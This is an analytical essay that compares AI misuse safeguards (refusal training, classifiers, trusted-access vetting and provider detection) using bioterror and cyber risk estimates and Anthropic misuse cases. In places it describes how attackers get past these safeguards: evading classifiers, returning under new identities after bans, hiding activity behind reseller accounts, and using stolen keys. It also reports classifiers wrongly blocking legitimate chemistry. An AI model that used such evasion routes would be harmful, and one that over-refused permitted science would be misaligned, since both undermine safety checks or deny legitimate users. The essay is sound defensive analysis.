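The figure is weaker than that conclusion. It comes from an analysis, largely by language models, of what participants wrote in their own words. Someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. So would someone who never met one. (The paper's abstract turns this into participants having "reported little difficulty", which is a stronger claim than having said nothing about it.)

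The study is also better evidence about refusal training than about classifiers. Participants could choose among models from several companies, all from mid-2025 or earlier, and could presumably switch if one refused. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the one Anthropic model on offer that the company had released under its stricter safety rules. To find out whether novices can get past its classifiers, a developer would have to give them a well-defended model and a realistic set of harmful requests, and time them. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how much novices gain when they get answers, and did that well.

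Even so, the result is bad news for refusal training. These people were paid by the hour to answer test questions and had no strong reason to persist, yet no more than about one in ten wrote that safeguards got in their way.

### Classifiers can also stop trained scientists

Classifiers can hinder experts as well as novices, contrary to the usual view. In the bird-flu case that Anthropic described, classifiers confined a skilled researcher to weaker models and took away most of the uplift. The best statistical evidence comes from how often classifiers wrongly block harmless questions. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from a broad exam-style test and 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test.

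If the blocks were independent, someone with three such graduate-level questions would have at least one blocked about 60% of the time. A hostile expert with equally advanced questions would presumably be blocked at least as often, before trying to get around the classifiers. The classifiers in this test therefore considerably affected experts, but only because they had trouble telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes without catching fewer attacks. As classifiers improve, they may block legitimate experts less often, and a hostile expert whose questions look like ordinary science will benefit too.

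In Anthropic's other case, the biological classifier hardly affected the toxin researchers' work, which shows that a classifier's effect on experts depends on what the developer builds it to catch. A developer can cover more of the work that experts do, but can then expect to block more scientists.

### Who pays for false refusals?

The overall rate of false refusals is now low. The prototype that withstood the bounty programme refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. A redesigned version covering the same weapons brought this down to about 1.7%. The chemical-weapons version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Participants in the bounty programme never attacked the redesigned versions directly, so the low false-refusal rates and the thousands of hours of human testing apply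 to different systems.

An extra 0.38% is 3,800 refusals in every million conversations. If attackers are as rare as Righetti estimates, nearly all of these would affect innocent people, some much more than others. The model's own training led it to refuse 3.6% of real users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers are therefore about nine times as likely to block a chemist as the average user, and more likely still to block a chemist with graduate-level questions.

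Refusal training and classifiers lead to about the same number of refused questions for chemists, but refusal training alone blocked 14% of the attempts at evasion, while the combination blocked 95%. The classifier therefore looks like a much better choice to make stricter against anyone who persists. Refusal training still has the advantage of covering every kind of harm, whereas a classifier for chemical weapons does nothing about a request for ransomware.

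Biologists probably face the same problem as chemists, though Sharma and colleagues' figures for specialist questions cover only chemistry. Security staff may have it worse, because someone defending a network often needs to know where it is weak, just as an intruder does. AISI's engineers, for example, have used leading AI models to look for misconfigurations in their research platform. AISI suggests that safeguards are easier to build where a capability has few innocent uses, which may partly explain why biology is better defended than most other fields. A cyber classifier as strict as the biological ones would block many defenders, and the most skilled attackers would have other tools.

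Zhang and colleagues argue that a plausible but wrong answer might deter people better than a refusal, which reveals that a safeguard has been triggered and may prompt a determined person to look for another route. Wrong answers would work best against novices, who can't check them, and worst against experts, who can. But they would also make a classifier's mistakes more harmful. If a classifier misjudged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions, honest chemists who asked those questions would get false information, some of it about handling hazardous materials, whereas after a refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

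A developer can instead relax the classifiers for people it has reason to trust. Classifier strictness is adjustable, and Sharma and colleagues set theirs to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false refusals under fixed limits. A developer could let a vetted laboratory ask graduate-level questions freely while applying a stricter setting to the public. That would remove most of the burden on scientists, but the classifier would no longer hinder any hostile expert who passed the vetting.

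## Whom do access controls and provider-side detection stop?

A developer that relaxes its classifiers for vetted users has to decide whom to trust, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide this differently. Provider-side detection applies to all users, vetted or not. Both safeguards can use information beyond a request's content.

### Who gets into the trusted-access programmes?

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Individuals and organisations can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. An individual must be at least 18, pay for a plan, protect the account with a physical security key and pass an identity check, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. Blue users get fewer refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for organisations,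 with rare exceptions. It covers authorised test attacks and gives access to models that OpenAI built for cybersecurity. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from approved network addresses.

Users need the higher tier, Red, to loosen the safeguards on stronger models. In late November 2026, a Blue user got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol kept its standard safeguards for everyone outside Red. Proof of identity can loosen the safeguards on an older model, but loosening them on the newest models also requires an approved employer.

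OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research only to organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and their research purpose must fit the institution's mission. The customer must also attest to its own precautions, such as channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. If it suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. These conditions cover biology work with OpenAI's general models. GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, has a separate application. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, only approved users at organisations with business contracts can get it, though laboratories at US universities have their own route. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind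 for life sciences research*, reports that OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in June.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, but only members of trusted-access programmes can use Mythos, whose safeguards allow cybersecurity and life-science work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, Fable still blocked professional biology questions in August 2026, so researchers in biology and chemistry had to use the company's Opus models instead. Anthropic was setting up a Mythos programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By October, the business news site Inc. Russia was reporting on a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives trusted organisations models with looser restrictions.

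Google DeepMind's cyber programme, Fairwind, favours defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company runs background checks on applicants. Partners may give access only to their own security teams and must track how employees use it. For biology, Google gives "trusted researchers" its latest systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), which announced this, gives no criteria for who counts as trusted. Google classes these as "low-risk" restricted releases, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

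### Keeping out experts without credentials

Vetting works against people whom classifiers struggle to stop. A trained virologist whose questions look like ordinary science may get answers from a classifier-protected model. But however ordinary her questions look, she can't join OpenAI's biology programme unless a laboratory currently employs her. Novices usually fail vetting too. An attacker could try to acquire credentials, but getting a post at a respected laboratory takes much longer than the hours or days that testers need to get past most classifiers.

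Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report is mildly encouraging on this point. Only one of the cases it covers, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, involved Fable or Mythos models. That case was distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. But Mythos was open only to vetted users, so we would expect few cases even if the vetting were poor. Anthropic can also count only the misuse it noticed.

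Vetting also denies attackers only the help that the restricted model gives beyond what the public can buy. If the public model already gives an attacker most of the help, restricting the better one achieves little. It therefore matters that Fable, the public twin of Mythos, blocks professional biology questions. Without that block, a virologist denied access to Mythos could get much the same help from Fable.

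Legitimate users who lack the required paperwork bear much of the burden of these safeguards. Before Daybreak expanded, many security staff faced high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can make work much harder for some researchers doing beneficial research. A small company may find it hard to qualify for looser restrictions. Inc. Russia describes a firm developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy whose founder was its only employee. He used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and went from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months. OpenAI's biology form includes insider-risk controls such as separating the duties of privileged staff, which is difficult for a company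 with one employee.

### The insider with real credentials

Vetting can establish a person's identity, employer and stated purpose, but not their intent. The best-known suspected insider is Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. He died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and named him as the sole attacker. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

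If the Justice Department was right, the attacker would have met every requirement of a programme like OpenAI's. He had a real identity and a reputable employer whose mission included studying anthrax.

How much this matters depends on the size of the programme. Righetti's central estimate is that 0.3 in every million biology PhDs would try to cause an epidemic each year. Among 10,000 vetted PhDs, that is one attempt every 330 years. His survey of experts implies one attempt every ten years among those 10,000, which he treats as an upper limit. For scale, Anthropic opened 10,000 free or discounted seats to scientists in August 2026, though those seats don't unlock Mythos.

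Even the lower rate isn't negligible, because the epidemics in Righetti's model are so large. Suppose access to the restricted model raises an expert's chance of making a virus by 20 percentage points, as in his main AI scenario. Multiplying 0.003 attempts a year by that gain, the two-thirds chance of getting past practical obstacles, the 20% chance that the virus causes an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 200 expected deaths a year. To be worth running, the programme would have to save more lives than that through better medicine. That seems plausible for a tool that speeds up vaccine design, but nobody has measured the lives saved or the deaths caused. Expected deaths also grow in proportion to enrolment, and would reach 3,000 a year if all 150,000 PhDs in Righetti's estimate joined.

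In the step-by-step calculation, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers removed about half of an expert's uplift. Vetting that stopped every hostile expert without credentials, and none with them, would do better than those classifiers only if fewer than about half of hostile experts have credentials. Nobody knows that share, but it could well be high, since people with professional training in virology tend to work in virology.

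Developers try to limit what an insider can do. SecurityBrief Asia reports that approved Daybreak users still face monitoring and restrictions on use, and OpenAI warns that some requests may be blocked even in the Red tier. OpenAI's biology terms leave much of this work to the employer, which is sensible because colleagues and managers see things that an AI company can't. But the employer vouches for its own controls, and a poorly run laboratory can give the same assurances as a good one. Vetting at least leaves a record of who used the model and when, which may deter some insiders or help investigators afterwards. Such investigations can take years, and the Justice Department took more than eight to close the anthrax case.

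The whole institution may also be the problem. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. These researchers could all have passed an identity check and described a respectable purpose in good faith, so vetting individuals would have been useless. A developer would have needed to know what the organisation was for, which Western governments struggled to find out.

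Finally, someone can steal credentials. Anthropic found that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, had used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key presumably belonged to a legitimate business. Requiring physical security keys and approved network addresses, as in Daybreak, makes this kind of theft harder, but it wouldn't stop an insider who logs in from his own desk.

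### Why almost every alarm is false

Provider-side detection has to distinguish attackers from all other users. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users in a year, and 1,000 of them are attackers. An automated check flags 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which would be excellent for such a system. It flags 900 attackers and about 1.2 million innocent people. Only about one in 1,300 flagged accounts belongs to an attacker, so the provider could not reasonably ban them all.

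Now suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged accounts, and that it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It flags 810 of the 900 attackers (90%) and 1,200 of the 1.2 million innocent people (0.1%), so about four in ten of the accounts still flagged belong to attackers. The second check cuts false flags by a factor of 1,000 and misses only 90 more attackers.

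The second check makes human review feasible. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million accounts from the first check would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full-time for a year. After the second check, eight investigators could spend a whole day on each of the 2,010 remaining accounts and finish in a year.

The result depends heavily on how many attackers there are. The table keeps the same 1.2 billion users and accuracy. Each cell gives the number of attackers flagged, then the number of innocent people flagged.

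| Attackers among the users | After one check | After two checks | After three checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.7 and 1.2 million | 2.4 and 1,200 | 2.2 and 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 900 and 1.2 million | 810 and 1,200 | 729 and 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 and 1.2 million | 81,000 and 1,200 | 72,900 and 1.2 |

Righetti expects about three would-be epidemic attackers worldwide in a year. After two checks, a provider looking for them would still be flagging about 500 innocent people for each attacker. With 100,000 attackers, which may be closer to the situation in cybercrime, more than 98% of the accounts flagged after two checks would belong to attackers. A provider could then ban those accounts automatically and correct mistakes through appeals. Detection with checks of the same quality is therefore much easier to run against common kinds of misuse than against the rarest and most destructive.

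### Are two checks really independent?

The calculation assumes that an innocent person flagged by the first check is no more likely than anyone else to be flagged by the second. This is unrealistic if both checks use the same conversations. A researcher who studies dangerous viruses will look suspicious to both for the same reason.

Suppose the 1.2 billion users include 10,000 scientists whose legitimate work always sets off both checks. Both checks then flag about 11,200 innocent accounts and 810 attackers, so only one flagged account in 15 belongs to an attacker. A third check of the same kind doesn't help much, because it flags the same 10,000 scientists. A developer would especially not want to ban these scientists, since they may be working on vaccines.

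A second check is therefore most useful if it looks at something else, such as who the user is, where they work or whether the account looks fake. In one of the biological cases in Anthropic's report, a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application to study changes to chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, that would affect how easily it spreads and evades immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic says the combination of the content and the institution led it to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked all of these exchanges.

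This kind of check needs data. Anthropic argues that protecting advanced biology will require information about accounts and institutions, and some records of what users do. Businesses that handle patient data or trade secrets often want no records kept, and some providers offer them an arrangement to store nothing, which reduces what those providers can detect. OpenAI doesn't include such an arrangement in Daybreak by default.

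### Why long use leaves more evidence

A single alarming question is weak evidence that the person who asked it is an attacker. Suppose an attacker is five times as likely as an innocent user to have a certain kind of conversation. With 1,000 attackers among 1.2 billion users, the odds that any given user is an attacker start at 1 to 1.2 million. They rise to 1 to 240,000 after one such conversation, 1 to 9,600 after three, and better than even after nine.

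An attacker who needs many answers therefore gives the provider much more evidence than one who needs a few. The trained biologist from the earlier example needs the model's help with 3 steps out of 50. After three suspicious conversations, the odds are still thousands to one against her being an attacker. A novice who needs help with all 50 steps would stand out long before the last one. Detection works well against heavy users, and experts are heavy users only if they have the AI system do much of their ordinary work. This is the opposite of the usual view that detection is mainly a safeguard against experts.

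The bird-flu researcher in Anthropic's report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. But a legitimate vaccine researcher might do the same, and fifty questions about one vaccine project aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence, because the provider could have learned what the project is from the first five. A longer exchange probably does raise the chance of a revealing detail. In another case, a researcher redesigning toxins wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague. A single question about protein design would not have revealed anything like that.

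A user's pattern of use may also indicate risk better than their knowledge does. Anthropic analyzed the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse and found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how far they get AI to coordinate the parts of an operation, rather than in technical skill. The company has updated its classifiers to look for the highest-risk users. Monitoring for orchestration doesn't require telling novices from experts, which is an advantage if that distinction is disappearing.

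Detection is also more likely to catch attackers who persist. If a provider had a 5% chance of noticing an attacker in each week of use, it would notice 19% of those who carry on for four weeks, 49% of those who carry on for three months and 93% of those who carry on for a year. A one-time barrier, by contrast, mostly hinders people who would soon have quit. On Righetti's figures, the few attackers who last a year do about 40% of all the work, so a safeguard that mostly catches persistent people may remove more risk than its overall catch rate suggests.

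But this works only against slow attacks. ShinyHunters affiliates needed only hours to get from first access to bulk theft at one software company, and about three hours to get from one stolen credential to full control of another victim's cloud systems. A 5% chance of detection per week is less than 1% per day. Since these groups attack many companies, detection might still protect the next victim, but it would come too late for the first.

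### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's report is the most detailed public account of what a provider sees when it looks for biological misuse. All five cases involve working scientists. The company drew no conclusion about their intent and withheld their names, institutions and countries.

Regional blocks, a form of access control, stopped none of the researchers, who all worked in places where Claude isn't available. The classifiers did better, but only on the subjects they were built for. They blocked the chikungunya application and kept the bird-flu researcher on two weak models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. But they let a third researcher use Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable the immune system, in work that focused on weakening the virus. They also largely let through the two projects on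 venoms and toxins.

The orthopoxvirus case shows how little evidence a short task leaves. The researcher needed Claude for about an hour and used a reseller's account, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A provider that treats an account as one person would see a single user with a dozen research interests. It could tell that something was wrong with the account, but would have difficulty working out what any one customer was doing.

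Anthropic says it issued the bans in the venom and toxin cases because the researchers broke its rules on where people may use Claude. It did not have to decide whether the research was dangerous, which was convenient because the venom project had an explicit medical purpose. If a scientist in a permitted country had done the same work under her own name, those rules would not have applied, and Anthropic would have had to judge the biology and her intent to justify a ban.

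Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. The figure is better evidence that the regional blocks let some users through than of weapons work, since none of these researchers should have had access.

### What does a ban achieve?

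The chikungunya investigation led Anthropic to the virologists' platform whose operator returned within days of a ban. Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the networks the platform used, and shared its findings with other AI companies and the authorities. But within weeks the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform again, and the chikungunya research continued.

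If all bans work this badly, detection removes very little risk. If each ban delays the attacker by three days, someone who keeps going for a year against the provider with a 5% chance of noticing them each week can expect two or three bans and lose about eight days, or 2% of the year. If the first detection instead leads to an arrest, the provider stops 93% of such attackers within the year with the same monitoring. Whether detection leads to an arrest depends on the police and on whether the attacker is somewhere they can reach.

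Identity checks make bans harder to get around, and they are manageable for a programme with a few thousand members. A service with over a billion users would have to collect identity documents from a large part of the world's population to stop a tiny number of people, some of whom would use someone else's documents.

A ban also can't undo help that a person has already received. Anthropic banned a user who had designed a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the platform ran on the customer's own machines and kept running without Claude. A group developing guided rockets in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that didn't depend on Claude when Anthropic banned its accounts. In cases like these, detection limits how much help an attacker gets from the AI system, so its value depends on how early it happens.

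### The attackers nobody caught

Five biological cases involving scientists are weak evidence that experts are the main problem, because Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases from the misuse it found. The 30-day search covered institutions linked to adversarial states, so it was bound to turn up scientists. A novice who asked openly for help with a weapon would probably have been refused, which would not make a notable case study. Insiders at universities in permitted countries, with real names and plausible projects, could be absent because there are none or because nobody noticed them.

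Providers could estimate how many attackers they miss with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose automated checks find 600 attackers, and investigators find 200 by other means, including 150 that the checks also found. The checks caught 75% of the attackers the investigators found. If the checks also caught 75% of all attackers, there were 800 in total. The two methods together found 650, so they missed 150.

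Anthropic found its 832 banned accounts through both automated safeguards and investigations, so it may have the data for an estimate like this, but readers can't work out the overlap from the total alone. The estimate would probably be too low, because the method assumes that the two searches are independent, and the chikungunya investigation began with an automated block. Anyone careful enough to avoid both searches would also be missing from both lists.

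A provider could instead hire people to behave like attackers, without telling its investigators, and count how many they catch. This would give a catch rate for known cases, much as Clymer and colleagues' developer uses hired testers to measure evasion time. The result would depend on how well the testers imitate real attackers. It would be least reliable for the credentialed insider, because twenty years in a virology laboratory and a laboratory-approved project are much harder to fake than a novice's questions.

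## At what mix of novices and experts does the ranking flip?

Nobody has measured what share of the harm from real attackers a real safeguard stops, for novices or for experts. We can still use the invented safeguards X and Y to work out what mix of attackers changes which safeguard is better. X stops 90% of novice harm and 20% of expert harm, which is roughly how people usually picture a classifier. Y stops 50% of novice harm and 70% of expert harm, which is roughly how they picture access controls combined with detection. We can use Righetti's figures for the attackers.

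### The crossover formula

Let N be the harm that novices would cause in a year because of the AI system, and let E be the same for experts. X stops a fraction xₙ of N and a fraction xₑ of E, and Y stops fractions yₙ and yₑ.

X then removes N·xₙ + E·xₑ, and Y removes N·yₙ + E·yₑ. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging, X removes more risk when

N(xₙ − yₙ) > E(yₑ − xₑ)

The left side is X's advantage among novices, and the right side is Y's advantage among experts. The crossover ratio of N to E is therefore (yₑ − xₑ) / (xₙ − yₙ), which is 1.25 for X and Y, as calculated earlier. Equivalently, Y is better once experts account for more than 44% of the harm that AI adds.

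If one safeguard is better against both groups, one side of the inequality is negative and no mix of attackers reverses the ranking. N and E can be in any unit, such as successful attacks, deaths or dollars, as long as both use the same one.

### Applying it to Righetti's figures

In Righetti's main AI scenario, the laboratory success rate rises to 40% for PhDs, 11% for STEM graduates and 1% for everyone else, and people without PhDs become twice as likely to try. The number of successful attempts per year is the number of people in each group multiplied by the share who could make the virus, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles and the share who would try. An attempt is successful if someone makes and releases a virus, whether or not it spreads.

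| Group | Successful attempts per year without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 0.0060 | 0.0121 | 0.0060 |
| STEM graduates | 0.0016 | 0.0343 | 0.0328 |
| Others | 0.0003 | 0.0104 | 0.0101 |
| All | 0.0079 | 0.0568 | 0.0489 |

If we count everyone without a PhD as a novice, N is about 0.043 and E is about 0.006. The ratio N/E is 7.1, well above the crossover at 1.25. X would prevent about 0.040 successful attempts a year, or 81% of the risk that AI adds, and Y would prevent about 0.026, or 52%.

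The table uses 67% for the share of PhDs who get past practical obstacles and 26% for the other two groups. Righetti's scenario tables have these numbers, but his summary table has 33% instead of 26%. With 33% the ratio would be 9, which favours X a little more. (The tables label the row as the share who would be caught, which seems to be a mistake, but reading it that way would only raise the ratio to about 40.)

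The choice of safeguard depends on N and E counting only what AI adds. Without AI, PhDs account for more than three-quarters of the successful attempts in the table, so a developer who considered only who is dangerous today would choose Y. But most of the risk AI adds comes from people who are hardly dangerous today, so X is better.

Headcounts alone would mislead in the other direction, because AI adds about 16 times as much risk per PhD who tries as per novice who tries. In the AI scenario, about 5.2 people without PhDs start an attempt each year, compared with 0.045 PhDs, so novices outnumber experts by more than 100 to 1. The ranking would flip if novices outnumbered experts by only 20 to 1, even though about 95% of would-be attackers would still have no advanced training.

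### Which inputs could reverse the order?

The ratio has to fall from 7.1 by a factor of about 5.7 to reach the crossover. Righetti gives a 90% interval for each of his inputs, so we can move each input, one at a time, to the end of its interval that favours Y.

Most changes to a single input don't flip the ranking. The ratio would be 2.7 with 400,000 PhDs instead of 150,000, 4.4 with 10 million STEM graduates instead of 20 million, 2.7 if only 10% of people without PhDs got past practical obstacles, and 2.2 if STEM graduates were a tenth as likely to try. X is still better in each case. The answer changes only when two inputs are unfavourable at once, such as 400,000 PhDs together with the 10% figure, which brings the ratio down to about 1.0.

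The exception is how likely PhDs are to try. Righetti's central estimate is 0.3 per million per year, with an interval from 0.03 to 3. Y becomes the better safeguard above about 1.7 per million. If we treat the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true rate has about an 11% chance of being higher than that. If the rate for everyone else is equally uncertain and independent of the PhD rate, the chance that Y is better rises to about 19%. But the two rates may well move together, for example because terrorism as a whole becomes more common. If they always rose and fell by the same factor, N and E would too, and the order would never flip. So the important unknown is how willing PhDs are to try compared with other people.

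Righetti treats his survey of experts and forecasters as an upper limit because its rates look too high to him. The survey can still help in choosing between X and Y, because the choice wouldn't change if respondents exaggerated everyone's intent by the same factor. They thought PhDs were about 100 times as likely to try as non-experts, whereas Righetti's figures make them 10 times as likely as STEM graduates and 30 times as likely as others. With the survey's rates in his AI scenario, the ratio is about 1.05 and Y is slightly better.

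The eleven people who reviewed the model also disagreed on this point. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become violent extremists, partly because they tend to be better off, while two argued the opposite. One comment in favour of a higher rate was that senior scientists' personalities might make them more susceptible. Another reviewer didn't accept that PhDs were 30 times more willing than people without STEM degrees. If PhDs were no more willing than STEM graduates, the ratio would be about 70 and Y could not come out ahead.

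The STEM graduates' rate also seems to depend on a mistake in the assassination-plot figures, and correcting it would cut the rate to about a sixth. If only that rate changed, the ratio would be 2.6, but STEM graduates would then be less willing to try than people without degrees, which would be odd. If we cut both rates to a sixth, the ratio falls to 1.2, just below the crossover, and X and Y would remove nearly the same amount of risk. The rates may also be too low, since many plots go unrecorded, but that affects the comparison only if unrecorded plots are more common in one group than in the other.

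### How much does AI help each group?

The gains in Righetti's scenario are assumptions, so they have no intervals. Transformer argues that the real risk of AI-enabled bioterrorism depends on whom the tools help most, and contrasts an ordinary mass shooter, who has no particular expertise, with someone who has a biochemistry PhD and a laboratory. The table shows how N and E change under different assumptions about AI's help. "PhDs" go from 20% to 40% in the laboratory unless a row lists different figures.

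| What AI does | N | E | Ratio | Better safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti's scenario | 0.0429 | 0.0060 | 7.1 | X |
| As above, but nobody becomes more willing to try | 0.0205 | 0.0060 | 3.4 | X |
| As above, but PhDs also become twice as willing | 0.0429 | 0.0181 | 2.4 | X |
| Righetti's scenario, but every PhD succeeds in the laboratory | 0.0429 | 0.0241 | 1.8 | X |
| STEM graduates reach only 2% and others only 0.2% | 0.0065 | 0.0060 | 1.1 | Y |
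| Everyone's chance in the laboratory doubles, and nobody becomes more willing | 0.0018 | 0.0060 | 0.3 | Y |

Greater help for PhDs doesn't flip the order by itself, however great it is. Even if AI made every PhD able to make the virus, the number of willing PhDs is so small that novices would still add 1.8 times as much risk. (The third row is also worth taking seriously, since if a better chance of success tempts a STEM graduate, it presumably tempts a PhD as well.)

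The ranking does flip if AI helps novices less. If people outside the two trained groups always succeed a tenth as often as STEM graduates, the crossover comes when AI raises STEM graduates' success rate from 1% to only a little over 2%. That is a gain of about one percentage point, while Righetti assumes ten.

In the last row, AI multiplies everyone's chance of success by the same factor, as a better textbook might, which could easily happen. N and E then have the same ratio as the risk without AI, which is 0.3. Y is therefore better whatever the factor is, as long as nobody's intent changes. X is better only if AI closes part of the gap between novices and experts, or draws in many more novices.

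The laboratory trial with 153 beginners doesn't settle which of these is closest to the truth. Beginners with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it, though an analysis added afterwards suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Applying that multiplier to the 6.6% who completed the core tasks without AI would give a gain of about 2.6 points. A STEM graduate in Righetti's model starts at 1%. Adding 2.6 points raises that to 3.6% and gives a ratio of about 2.2, so X is better. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.4% and gives a ratio of about 0.5, so Y is better. Both calculations keep the doubling of intent among novices and the 20-point gain for PhDs.

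There is even less evidence for that 20-point gain. If PhDs gained only 4 points, X would be better on either reading of the trial. A trial of AI with trained biologists would therefore help decide between the safeguards, even though X is designed to stop novices. Its result would matter most if novices turn out to gain little.

The six subject-matter experts who reviewed Righetti's model expected AI to help attackers less than he did. Their median estimate was that AI would raise the number of people able to carry out an attack from 75,000 to 350,000, while he estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000. If the whole difference between these estimates is among people without PhDs, the ratio falls to about 2, and X is still slightly better. Some of the experts might instead have expected a smaller gain for PhDs, which would raise the ratio again.

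Cyberattacks need a separate calculation for each type of attack, because *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped low-level or high-level attackers more. N and E would also have to include changes in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, as well as in the chance of success. If X is better against one type of attack and Y against another, a developer would have to weigh the types against each other before choosing one safeguard for the whole product.

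### What if experts do more damage?

Righetti gives every group the same 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic and the same average death toll, so both numbers cancel out of the ratio. They wouldn't cancel if a PhD's success did more harm than a novice's, and Y would be better once it did about 5.7 times as much.

Most reviewers thought there was some difference between groups, and the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave different chances of an epidemic for different groups. Some wrote that a biologist would be more likely to choose a dangerous virus and to keep it dangerous while growing it. One commenter expected that PhDs in molecular biology could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates.

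It isn't clear whether that comment refers to harm per successful attack or harm per person who tries. If it means harm per successful attack, Y is far better, and removes nearly three times as much risk as X at the lower figure of 100. But the comment appears among those on expected deaths, so the reviewer may have meant harm per person who tries. In that case, Righetti's model already accounts for most of a 100-fold difference, because without AI a PhD who tries is about 50 times as likely to release a virus as a STEM graduate who tries. That leaves only a factor of 2 for harm per success, which is too little to reach 5.7. A 1,000-fold difference would leave a factor of about 20, which is enough.

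The estimates behind Righetti's 20% also limit how much an expert could gain by choosing a better virus. He multiplies a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. A PhD who always picked correctly and always spread it successfully would have a 40% chance, at most two and a half times the chance those numbers give everyone. To reach 5.7, the resulting epidemic would also have to kill more than twice as many people, or novices would have to be worse at choosing than he assumes.

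Experts could do much more harm if AI helped them create something new. In Righetti's second scenario, AI also helps discover viruses, which raises the chance of an epidemic to 30% and the average death toll to 10 million. He applies this to all three groups, which gives a ratio of about 4, so X is still better. If only PhDs could use that help, the ratio would be about 0.65 and Y would be better. A developer that believes its system is nearing this ability should therefore ask who could use it as well as how dangerous it is. The Anthropic tests in which biologists got better but still flawed protocols suggest that experts would benefit first, but nobody has tested novices and experts on the same discovery task.

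### What if the safeguards work differently?

So far, X has stayed at 90% against novices and 20% against experts, and Y at 50% and 70%. At Righetti's ratio of 7.1, the ranking depends much more on X's lead over Y among novices than on any other number. That lead is 40 percentage points in the example, and if the expert percentages don't change, X stays ahead as long as the lead is more than about 7 points. X could fall to 57% against novices, or Y could rise to 83%, before the order changed.

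Improving Y against experts achieves much less. If Y stopped every expert, the crossover ratio would rise from 1.25 to 2, still far below 7.1. A developer that wanted access controls to overtake classifiers at this mix of attackers would have to make them work against novices, for instance by restricting dangerous biology to a programme that admits only employees of research institutions. Stricter vetting of scientists would remove some risk but wouldn't change the ranking.

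The step-by-step calculation based on Anthropic's 2025 classifier tests gives three possible versions of X. The table compares them with Y, which prevents 0.026 successful attempts a year in every row.

| Version of X | Novice harm stopped | Expert harm stopped | Crossover ratio | Attempts X removes per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 90% | 20% | 1.25 | 0.040 |
| Each step is independent, with one try | over 99.9% | 47% | 0.46 | 0.046 |
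| Each step is independent, with two tries | 93% | 14% | 1.3 | 0.041 |
| One method of evasion works on every step or on none | 40% | 34% | none | 0.019 |

X is better in the first three rows. In the last row, Y is better against both novices and experts, so the mix of attackers doesn't matter. The case for X therefore depends less on the exact percentages than on whether attackers can find one method that works on everything. If they can, we have no reason to expect the ranking to flip as the mix changes.

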